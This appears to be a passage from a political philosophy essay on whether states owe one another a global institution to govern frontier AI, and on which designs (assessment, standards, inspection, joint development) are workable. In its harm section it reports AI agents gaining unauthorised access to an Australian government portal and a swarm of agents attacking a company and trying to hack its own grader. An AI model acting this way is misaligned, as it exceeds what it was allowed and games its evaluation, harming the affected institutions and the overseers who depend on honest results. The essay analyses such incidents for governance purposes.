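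Maltais argues that sovereignty can be divided in practice, as when European Union members share authority over trade but keep control of their own defence. This contradicts an older theory that a single supreme authority must govern everything within a territory. He adds that if sovereignty were indivisible, the only choice would be between the present system and a world state, and every good reason for global authority over some issue would also be a reason for a world state. He does not think that climate change alone comes close to justifying one.

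Dividing authority also limits the harm a bad institution can do. If a climate body sets foolish targets, countries still have their own courts, police and armies, and they can resist or withdraw. A world government that nobody could leave would be far more dangerous if it went wrong, and strengthening a limited body that has worked well is much easier than dismantling a powerful one that has not. Some people will still see the freedom to withdraw as a weakness, since the countries most likely to use it may be the ones that most need restraint.

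Maltais warns, however, that a climate institution with limited powers could try to keep its influence after emissions had fallen by taking on a vaguer goal, such as sustainable development. Its founders could reduce this risk by giving it a short list of powers and requiring members to approve any addition. They could also let it set each country's total emissions or a minimum carbon price, while letting national governments choose between nuclear power, wind farms and less flying.

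Separate global bodies can also conflict with one another. A climate authority might order tariffs that break World Trade Organization rules, and countries would then not know which body to obey. States would have to agree in advance which rules take priority, or let a court decide. This is a drawback of dividing authority, but federal countries deal with similar conflicts all the time, and a court could settle these disputes without governing anything else.

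## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions of the duty

A few companies in a few countries build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, but people everywhere may have to live with the results, much as they would if one country cooled the planet on its own. This creates a duty to build a common institution only if claims of justice are at stake, people cannot secure them without such an institution, and an acceptable one is attainable without unreasonable burden. Whether the third condition is met depends heavily on the kind of institution proposed, but one can examine the first two without choosing a design.

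People in a country with no AI developers might claim that foreign AI systems must not harm them, that they should have a say in decisions about those systems, or that they should receive some of the benefits. One of these claims can be justified or met without the others. If a chemical plant stands upstream of a village, the villagers can certainly demand that it not poison their water. They may also be entitled to a hearing before the owners decide how much risk of a leak is acceptable. A claim to part of the profits would need a different argument, and owners who shared the profits could still poison the water.

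### Harm across borders

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, was researching public medical spending for OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions it did not intend. The company found no evidence that they had opened patient records.

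The damage seems to have been small. The Head Topics report *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the private files contained general Medicare data and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor. The case is therefore weak evidence that frontier AI threatens anyone with grave harm.

How Australia found out is more worrying. The government's own systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August, but it did not notify the government until 10 September, when, according to Head Topics, it used a low-level public email inbox. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. Like the residents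 in Smith's example, who depend on a well-meaning man to open their door, Australians had to rely on a foreign company's goodwill to learn that its system had entered one of their public institutions.

Waldron's duty not to undermine just institutions abroad explains only part of what went wrong. The French agents in his example meant to break New Zealand's laws, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agent to enter the portal. Blaming the company requires a standard for how carefully developers must control their agents and how quickly they must report failures. Head Topics says the agent broke no current law, but this is a single second-hand report, and the Australian police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. If that report is correct, the two sides were rather like Kant's families by the stream, with no common rule to settle what they owed each other.

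The case for grave harm depends on predictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), bases his prediction on another incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take control of computers across the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

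Amodei knows these systems well, but his company sells them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. His forecast could be right even if it suits his company, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

However, people can have a claim to protection before a disaster happens. Those who live below a cracked dam may demand repairs even if the dam will probably hold. They need only show that the danger is serious and that the owner could reduce it at a reasonable cost. People abroad would have a strong claim to safeguards if frontier AI had a one per cent chance of causing damage on the scale Amodei describes, but not if the chance were one in a billion. The first condition is therefore met for safety from harm if the risk is more than negligible. Informed people disagree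 about how large the risk is, but the incidents of 2026 make it harder to be confident that it is negligible.

### A say in decisions

A decision can affect people greatly without giving them a right to take part in it. If a Korean company designs a better phone, it may bankrupt a Finnish competitor and put thousands of people out of work, but few would say the Finns should have had a vote on the design.

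Decisions that expose people to danger are different. A developer that decides how much testing is enough also decides how much risk is acceptable for people who will never use its products. Developers cannot settle this by expertise alone, because it involves weighing different people's interests. Amodei hopes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right on both points, slowing down protects some people and makes others wait longer for a cure. Conscientious people will disagree about how long the wait should be, much as Stilz expects them to disagree about the right target for global warming.

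Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and he wants democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. But even if governments took charge of both steps, a country without AI developers, such as Kenya, would have no obvious part in them. If the risks extend to Kenya, Kenyans seem to have a reasonable complaint about being left out of decisions about risk, but this does not entitle them to a say over what an American company charges or which languages its chatbot supports.

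Within a country, people can demand more. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies Rawls's idea of the basic structure to algorithms that influence who gets bail, welfare payments or a loan. It argues that these systems now profoundly affect people's prospects and help determine whether background conditions stay fair over time. Citizens are therefore entitled to a public justification of how the systems work, and an official cannot justify using one merely by citing a private organisation's goals.

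Suppose a Kenyan ministry used an American model to decide who receives food aid. Applicants could demand that the ministry explain its decisions. If the developer kept the model's workings secret, the ministry would have to find another model or let its own staff decide. The applicants' complaint would be against their own government, so it mainly supports national rules about how public bodies use AI. It would support international rules only if governments had no acceptable alternative to a few foreign systems.

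### A share of the benefits

In the early seventeenth century the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) use this story in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* to introduce their Central Claim, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. To benefit materially, people must actually receive some good or service, not merely have the opportunity to obtain it. Technology is "advanced" in their sense if it transforms many parts of life and could create enormous value, and they think AI may soon fit this description.

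Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish this claim from a right to a say in governing the technology, and from a claim that someone should control its risks, though they think both are probably justified too. They do not argue for equal shares. They think inventors may deserve more than others but are not entitled to keep all the benefits.

They give five arguments. People have a human right to basic goods, and technology is sometimes the only or best way to provide them. Developers can often do a great deal of good at relatively little cost. It is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they are born. AI also draws on centuries of shared knowledge and on the work of people all over the world, who should get something in return. The fifth argument concerns global economic institutions, and it bears most directly on the dispute with Nagel:

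1. Principles of distributive justice apply to a practice if it involves cooperation on a large scale, enforces its rules with sanctions, and profoundly affects people who did not choose it.
2. The world economy is such a practice.
3. So principles of distributive justice apply to it, though they may be weaker than the principles that apply within a state.
4. The world economy falls far short of even these weaker principles.
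5. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for improving it, especially those who benefit from it or have the power to change it.
6. AI developers benefit from the world economy and control an unusually powerful means of raising living standards.
7. So they have a responsibility to use the benefits of AI to help remedy the injustice.

To support the fourth step, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite 650 million people who go hungry and 150 million children with stunted growth. They also cite trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries and destabilise those in poor ones. The argument requires only that some of the world economy's rules are unfair and cause foreseeable hardship. A critic could therefore point out that hunger has many causes, including war and bad government at home, without refuting it.

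The first three steps resemble Walton's argument about the World Trade Organization, and they are more plausible if weaker principles are allowed. The connection with AI is less convincing. If an unfair trade rule lowers the price that a farmer in Mali gets for her cotton, the natural remedy is to change the rule or compensate her. It isn't obvious why she would have a claim on AI rather than on the profits of banks or oil companies, which also benefit from the world economy. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that governments are not making the other reforms and that new technology can do a lot for poor countries. This is a good reason to use AI as a remedy, but it suggests that she has a claim to some adequate remedy, which would lapse if the world economy became fair.

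The argument also depends partly on taking up the slack, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that when governments fail to correct an injustice, others who can help may have to step in. Valentini would say that any help beyond a developer's fair share is beneficence, which nobody can demand as a right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can avoid this objection where a developer has profited from an unfair rule, because correcting that unfairness is part of its fair share.

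Everyone could have a claim to benefit from AI without anyone having a duty to found an institution that distributes the benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how the benefits should be distributed, and they observe that ordinary markets have already spread some consumer AI very widely. They suggest only in a footnote that developers may have a responsibility to help build laws and institutions. But they also give reasons to think that markets will not be enough: two billion people have no internet access, many countries lack the infrastructure to run advanced systems, and companies have little incentive to design products for people who cannot pay. A duty to create institutions would have to focus on gaps like these.

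The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* discusses countries that want to buy AI technology and cannot. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, mainly to keep them from China, but its rules have also covered other countries, including Lebanon and Libya. The article draws on the philosopher Aaron James, who thinks trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part, and on Valentini's view that coercive economic rules can be incompatible with equal respect for persons. A complaint about being prevented from buying is easier to defend than a claim to a share of the profits, because a government that blocks a sale stops a willing seller from dealing with a willing buyer, which is more than declining to be generous.

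Defenders of the controls reply that advanced chips can help hostile armies, and that a country with a comfortable lead can develop AI more carefully. The article responds that companies find ways around the controls, that the controls encourage China to make its own chips, and that governments can use security as a pretext for protecting their industries. Neither side's case seems decisive, but their disagreement shows that claims to safety can conflict with claims to benefits. The United States now decides alone how to balance them, although it has a large interest in the result.

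### Pressure from competitors

A common institution is needed only if developers and governments would not protect people adequately without one. The best evidence that they would not is how they behave when they expect their rivals to go ahead.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that set safeguards for each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic has since dropped that promise. Its new policy took effect in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong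 protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do safety research.

This is the assurance problem, described by a company that says it faces it. A company that wants to keep selling its products also has a reason to conclude that stopping would be pointless. Goodin's test is whether it would have paused if its competitors had, and nobody can observe that directly. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors", so the company still ties some of its promises to what others do. A clear promise to pause if the other leading developers did would be better evidence that the company is willing to pause than any statement about what competition makes impossible.

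Anthropic's motives may not matter much to the people at risk. Either the company wanted to keep its promise and competition prevented it from doing so, or it did not want to and the promise was never a reliable protection. Both possibilities give people reason to want a rule that a developer cannot drop when it becomes inconvenient.

How strong the rule must be depends on what developers want. In an example with invented numbers, two developers each choose to go slowly or to race. Each gets 4 units if both go slowly and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other developer goes slowly with probability *p*, going slowly is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Going slowly is better when *p* is more than two thirds, so each developer would go slowly if inspectors could assure it that the other was very likely to do the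 same.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 units, because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however likely the other is to go slowly. Inspectors would not change anyone's decision unless they could trigger a penalty, and the penalty for racing would have to exceed 2 units to make going slowly the better choice whatever the other does.

Amodei describes something like the first situation. He says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, partly so that companies can verify one another's promises. He has committed Anthropic to this whatever other companies do. But he says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law, for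 instance, often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Governments also compete. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers operate in many jurisdictions at once, and warns that states with weaker rules may gain an advantage in developing some kinds of AI, which can start a race to the bottom. Some reactions to Amodei's essay fit this prediction. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

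Amodei's own position reflects some of the same rivalry. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. If the Chinese government reasons in the same way about the United States, each country's refusal to stop gives the other a reason to continue, as with the tourists who would not move the boulder.

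But some unilateral steps can still work despite rivalry. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. If so, the United States could make its own companies give up some of that lead to improve safety, without waiting for other countries to agree. Competitive pressure is a stronger argument for outside rules on individual companies than on the leading country.

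### What could work without a global body

Before the Second World War, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The two governments sent the dispute to a special tribunal, which made Canada pay compensation and ordered limits on the fumes. They did not need a global pollution authority, because everyone knew where the fumes came from, the damage was repairable, and both governments were willing to accept the result. Many disputes about AI may be similar. In the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI identified its own agent and the harm was slight.

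National law can also affect companies abroad. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers that offer their systems in the EU. After the Medicare breach, Australia announced that it would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and harmful behaviour by their systems. It also plans a regulator with the power to test models, oversee security throughout their development and impose significant penalties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report breaches. If these laws work, Australians will no longer have to rely on a company choosing to tell them about the next breach, and no global institution will have been necessary.

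The protection depends on the country having something the company wants. Developers will probably accept many conditions to keep their customers in the EU, and perhaps in Australia. A Pacific island state with a hundred thousand people has little leverage over them, but an AI agent can enter its government's computers just as easily. National law also works better once a system is on sale than during its development. If an experimental model escaped from a laboratory in California, a regulator in Canberra could fine the company, but a fine would not undo serious damage.

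The laws of the countries where developers work do not have this weakness. The principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November include compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A US law along these lines would directly bind several of the leading developers. It would also protect foreigners, but only as long as American voters and politicians wanted it to.

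Agreement among a few states may be enough to control the most dangerous AI work, because few countries can build frontier AI. Climate policy, by contrast, has to reach every major source of emissions. According to the Cairo Review article, practically no country except the United States and China has a leading AI company, and the American company Nvidia sells about 80 per cent of the chips for training AI models. Washington and Beijing could therefore control much of the risk if they trusted each other enough. Amodei says the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is a very small start.

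Such an agreement would be a common institution, but not a global one. Its main defect would be that two governments would choose the level of risk for everyone else, which is the defect Stilz finds in a climate club. It might also stop working, because some developers publish their models and anyone with a suitable data centre can run them. If dangerous capabilities spread in this way, the agreement would leave more and more of the risk uncontrolled.

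Technical standards can spread without any government. Web browsers warn people away from sites that lack a valid security certificate, so site owners worldwide obtain certificates to avoid losing visitors. Cloud companies could similarly refuse customers whose AI agents did not meet a security standard. This approach works well when a standard is cheap to meet and companies that don't meet it lose business. It is less likely to work for a standard that requires developers to delay their most profitable product by a year.

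Finally, some people may doubt that the risk is large enough to justify anything new. Those who think AI systems will never be able to do catastrophic damage have no reason to want a global body to prevent it, but those who find the evidence too thin have a reason to want better evidence. Companies that choose which incidents to report are a poor source of it. Their doubt therefore counts against expensive restrictions on development but gives some support to a shared system for reporting and investigating incidents.

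Whether a common institution is needed therefore depends on which claim it would secure. Larger countries can use their own laws to get much of the protection they need against incidents like the Medicare breach, though small countries may need to act together. Limits on the most dangerous development seem to need an agreement that covers every country capable of it, because each will otherwise be tempted to use the others' development as an excuse for its own. Such an agreement would currently need to cover only a few countries, but a wider institution will be needed if more countries become able to build such systems, or if people elsewhere are entitled to a say. The case for an institution to share AI's benefits is strongest where poor countries have urgent needs that neither companies nor existing aid will meet.

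### What Nagel's view implies

Nagel could accept much of this. AI agents that shut down hospitals, or a person who used AI to design a deadly virus, would damage the interests that his humanitarian minimum protects, and he accepts that protecting those interests can require international institutions. Governments could therefore have a duty to cooperate on dangerous AI even if people in different countries have no duties of socioeconomic justice to one another.

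This duty is a natural duty of justice in the broad sense that Nagel accepts, and it need not be one of beneficence. The farmers in Washington State who complained about the fumes were not asking Canada for a favour. A government that lets its companies expose foreigners to grave danger differs from Valentini's Jenny, who meets a hungry stranger she has done nothing to endanger. The people at risk may demand that the government control the danger, and it cannot reply that the resources needed for safety testing are its own to give or withhold.

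Nagel's view gives less support to the claim that people should have a say. An institution could protect people from extreme threats without consulting them, and Nagel thinks stronger demands on institutions depend on someone imposing rules in people's name. But somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable and how much delay is worthwhile, and the people who bear the risk have an interest in that decision whether or not they share a sovereign with those who make it. Weak statism can explain this interest better than Nagel's view can. Under weak statism, Kenyans may demand that an international body consider their interests when it sets limits on risk, even if they may not demand equal incomes.

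The case for a claim to AI's benefits differs above and below the humanitarian minimum. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin their human rights argument with Nagel's own statement of that minimum. If a cheap AI system could diagnose tuberculosis in districts without doctors, then on Nagel's principles, rich countries should help supply it, as long as they can do so without serious sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most human rights, and that their argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

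Beyond that point, Nagel would reject the first step of their argument from economic institutions, because he does not think cooperation, sanctions and large effects are enough to create claims of socioeconomic justice. If AI made Americans five times richer and left the Portuguese comfortable but no better off, he would see no injustice, though a cosmopolitan might well see one. Someone who accepts weak statism would ask whether unfair rules on trade or patents had contributed to the gap.

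On Nagel's view, a strong AI authority could create new demands of justice. A body that licensed AI systems worldwide for the safety of humanity, and expected everyone to obey its rules, might act in people's name in the broad sense that he applies to military occupations. It would govern a much smaller part of life than a state does, so these demands would probably concern how it distributed the burdens and benefits of AI, not how countries distributed income in general. Governments that want to avoid even these demands have a reason to keep the body weak, although a stronger one might protect people better.

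## What the duty would require for a global AI body

The duty has two remaining conditions. An acceptable institution must be attainable, and the people who have to build it must be able to do so without an unreasonable burden. Whether these conditions are met depends on what the institution would do. Governments can set up a scientific panel by voting for it at the United Nations and giving it a small budget. An inspectorate that could shut down data centres in the United States or China would need the cooperation of both countries, and neither has offered it. A government can therefore have a duty to help set up the panel without yet having a duty to pay for the inspectorate.

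### What exists in December 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with forty experts serving in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss the panel's findings. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, so the panel can exist without American approval.

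China has founded a separate organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims do not oblige any member to test or delay a model. China still says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to a foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China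 is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The United States and China also began a dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, lead it, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). They held a first exchange on risks and benefits that month, promised another by the end of November, and agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The summit between the two presidents a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the second exchange, but it is unclear whether it took place.

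The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An unwritten understanding that nobody can check falls far short of an institution in Rawls's sense.

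Six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House in September 2026. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

None of these arrangements makes binding rules for developers of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it excludes national defence and lets each government decide how to apply its principles to private companies.

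The incident channel may still be the most useful of them, because it deals with a danger that both governments fear. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each country would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff for the job. A government cannot pass on a warning that its companies withhold, and OpenAI could have withheld one after its agent entered the Medicare portal. Each country could pass a reporting law without waiting for the other.

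### Four possible designs

A global AI body could assess evidence, set standards, inspect developers or build AI itself. One organisation might do several of these things, but they require very different amounts of power.

| Function | Claim it would mainly secure | Authority it needs | Without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Knowledge of the risks | Access to evidence | Works, with gaps |
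| Standards and certification | Safety of systems on sale | Members' control over their own markets | Works if enough buyers join |
| Inspection with enforcement | Safety during development | Entry to data centres, and penalties | Does not work |
| Joint development | A share of the benefits | A large budget and control of the models | Works for systems behind the frontier |

The usual model for *scientific assessment* is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has no power over anyone's emissions. A similar AI panel would help people in countries without AI developers understand the risks that others impose on them. Without reliable information, they could hardly make good use of a vote on those risks.

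The comparison with climate science fails because evidence about frontier AI is harder to obtain. Scientists in any country can measure the temperature of the sea, but much of the evidence about frontier AI concerns models that companies have not released. If developers disclose ten serious incidents one year and five the next, outsiders cannot tell whether the systems became safer or the companies became less open. The governments of the leading states could solve this by requiring developers to give the panel their records. The panel could then estimate the size of a risk, but it would have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept.

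*Standards* can be effective even if the body that sets them cannot enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aircraft and crews, and national authorities certify their own airlines. Other countries do not have to recognise certificates that fall below the minimum standards, so an airline that wants to fly abroad has a strong reason to meet those standards.

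Smaller countries could use the same method on AI developers if they acted together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting a safety standard would cost a developer $2 billion a year, and that it earns $100 million a year in each of thirty medium-sized countries. The developer would leave a single country that insisted on the standard, but it would comply if all thirty insisted, because leaving them all would lose it $3 billion a year. Complying becomes cheaper than leaving once 21 countries take part. A treaty that took effect only at that number would protect each country from losing access to AI by insisting on the standard before enough others had joined.

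The standard would work best for systems already on sale. Members could also require developers to certify how they contain experimental models, but someone would have to check those certificates in the developer's own country. The United States might treat the standard as a trade barrier and retaliate. Thirty countries could bear retaliation more easily than one, though it would still add to their costs.

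*Inspection* would deal with danger during development more directly. Its usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot punish violations itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Those five are also the countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate on the same lines would be stricter with countries that have no frontier developers than with those that do, when it should be the reverse.

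An effective inspectorate would need to know where the large collections of advanced chips are, enter the buildings, examine what the chips are doing and order a developer to stop. Uranium is easier to inspect in some ways, since nobody can copy it in a few minutes and send it abroad. The less often inspectors caught developers that raced, the larger the penalty for racing would have to be. In the earlier example of two developers who could go slowly or race, the penalty had to exceed 2 units when the winner took most of the market, assuming inspectors always caught a developer that raced. If they caught it half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 4 units, and if they caught it one time in ten, 20 units. No one could credibly threaten the United States or China with a very large penalty, so the body's founders would do better to spend their effort on detection.

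A body with these powers would need the two leading states in order to work, but they could build it by themselves, perhaps by extending the incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons in 1972. This sequence suggests that rivals who begin by exchanging warnings can later accept limits, although the hotline did not cause the treaty.

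*Joint development* would mean that several countries build advanced AI together. Supporters often compare it with CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed after the Soviet Union objected to having no veto over punishments and to the Americans keeping their bombs until the system was in place.

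A joint AI project would face a similar difficulty if it tried to replace national ones, because the leading country would have to give up its advantage before it could be sure that the others would comply. If the project competed with existing companies instead, it would add another developer to the race. A joint project makes more sense as a way of sharing benefits. For example, a group of African governments could pay for a system that diagnoses tuberculosis from chest X-rays, works in local languages and runs on cheap equipment. This would not need the most capable models, and it would help secure the claim to benefits that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend.

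Of these designs, scientific assessment already exists in a weak form, and joint standards are attainable if enough countries want them. Serious inspection is attainable only if the US and Chinese governments change their policies, which both have the power to do.

### Who would govern the body

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal think discussions of AI governance focus too much on outcomes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, they argue that good governance also depends on who makes the decisions and how. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, which means roughly that the people an authority governs can take part as equals in controlling it.

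Erman and Furendal distinguish governance *of* AI, such as rules for developers, from governance *by* AI, in which institutions use AI systems to make or prepare their decisions. An international agency could raise problems of both kinds if it used a company's model to decide which of that company's competitors to inspect. They argue that the requirements of legitimacy vary with the kind of authority a body has and the kind of decision it makes, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties that legitimacy requires. In an earlier article, they say that fairness covers how the benefits and burdens of AI are distributed as well as how AI systems treat individuals.

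Their conclusion is plausible for the present arrangements. Two governments and a handful of companies make most of the important decisions about AI, and Kenyans have no vote over who leads any of them. China's new organisation includes many more countries, but a vote for each government gives no say to citizens who cannot choose their government.

However, if every global body had to meet a demanding democratic standard before it started work, none could start, and the companies would go on deciding. A democratic requirement is easier to defend if it grows with a body's power. Forty scientists who publish a report do not rule anybody, so they need independence more than an election. A standards body should let the countries that must live with its standards vote on them. An inspectorate could leave technical judgements to experts, as long as an assembly representing more than the leading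 states set the limits on risk and could dismiss them. Founders could also fix a date by which members must renegotiate how votes are divided, as with the unfair but useful carbon authority.

### Objections

The most immediate objection is that the United States will not agree. Trump has said it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

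The United States seems firm in refusing a global regulator or a slowdown, but open to narrower arrangements. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that in November Trump said he and Xi both wanted AI regulations for safety. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech report on the Shenzhen meeting, he called safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" a positive thing, but when journalists asked what this meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. American policy may also change under another president or after a serious accident.

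A government that refuses still has the duty. Like the tourists who would not move the boulder, the United States cannot cite its own unwillingness as proof that an inspectorate is impossible. Its refusal does change what other countries must do. They need not pay now for inspectors who would have nowhere to inspect, but they can plan how inspections would work and train people to carry them out. Gilabert's dynamic duties cover this preparation.

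A global body might also entrench the states and firms that already lead. If a licence to train a frontier model cost $50 million, the largest companies could easily pay, but a university might have to give up. Leading companies would also supply most of the experts who understood the rules, and might write the rules to suit their own methods. Countries that are behind could be held back too. The United States has recently tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, and China would be suspicious of safety rules that froze the American lead.

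These are good reasons to design the body carefully. Its strictest rules could apply only to systems above a high level of capability, and its fees could rise with a developer's revenue. Countries without developers could have enough votes to block rules that protect incumbents. Without a global body, the leading companies would still have their advantage, and their power would have no outside check.

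A powerful body could also become dangerous. Whoever controlled a joint project with the world's most capable AI might be able to dominate every government that founded it. This objection is very serious for joint development at the frontier, because no comparable system would exist outside the project to resist it. It has less force against an inspectorate that cannot own or operate models. Founders should therefore separate the power to inspect from the power to build, and require the agency that detects a violation to ask a different body to impose the penalty. If the only workable design put all these powers in the same hands, I doubt anyone would have a duty to help create it.

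Delaying AI could also cause deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new AI-designed treatments would save a million lives a year, and that a global rule delays them by one year. If the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves a million lives on average, as many as it loses. If it lowers the chance by a full percentage point, it saves ten times as many as it loses. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, which is a good reason to fund scientific assessment before anyone imposes a long delay. The objection also does not apply to most of the designs, since incident reports and shared evidence need not delay treatments. A rule that does cause delay could exempt narrow medical systems that pose little danger.

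Finally, governments may set rules before they understand what they are regulating. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A threshold like this can become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing. But rules can include a way of changing them. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without a new ratification. An AI treaty could likewise keep the duty to report and inspect fixed while letting members revise the technical thresholds every year. Waiting also has a drawback, because companies will have invested more in whatever the later rules would forbid.

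### What each party would have to do

The United States and China have the most demanding duties, because they can control the companies that create most of the risk. Some of these duties apply regardless of what anyone else does. Each government should require its developers to report serious incidents, and should warn any country that an incident affects, including countries too small to retaliate. Each should also let the UN panel see the evidence it needs, and China could show that it means what it says about the UN's central role by doing so first.

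Limits on development are different because each government fears that the other will go ahead. A conditional pledge would suit both. Each could promise to admit joint inspectors to its largest data centres once the other had accepted the same terms. If the other refused, the pledging government would reveal no secrets and lose almost nothing. Neither government has made such an offer, and their rivalry does not excuse this.

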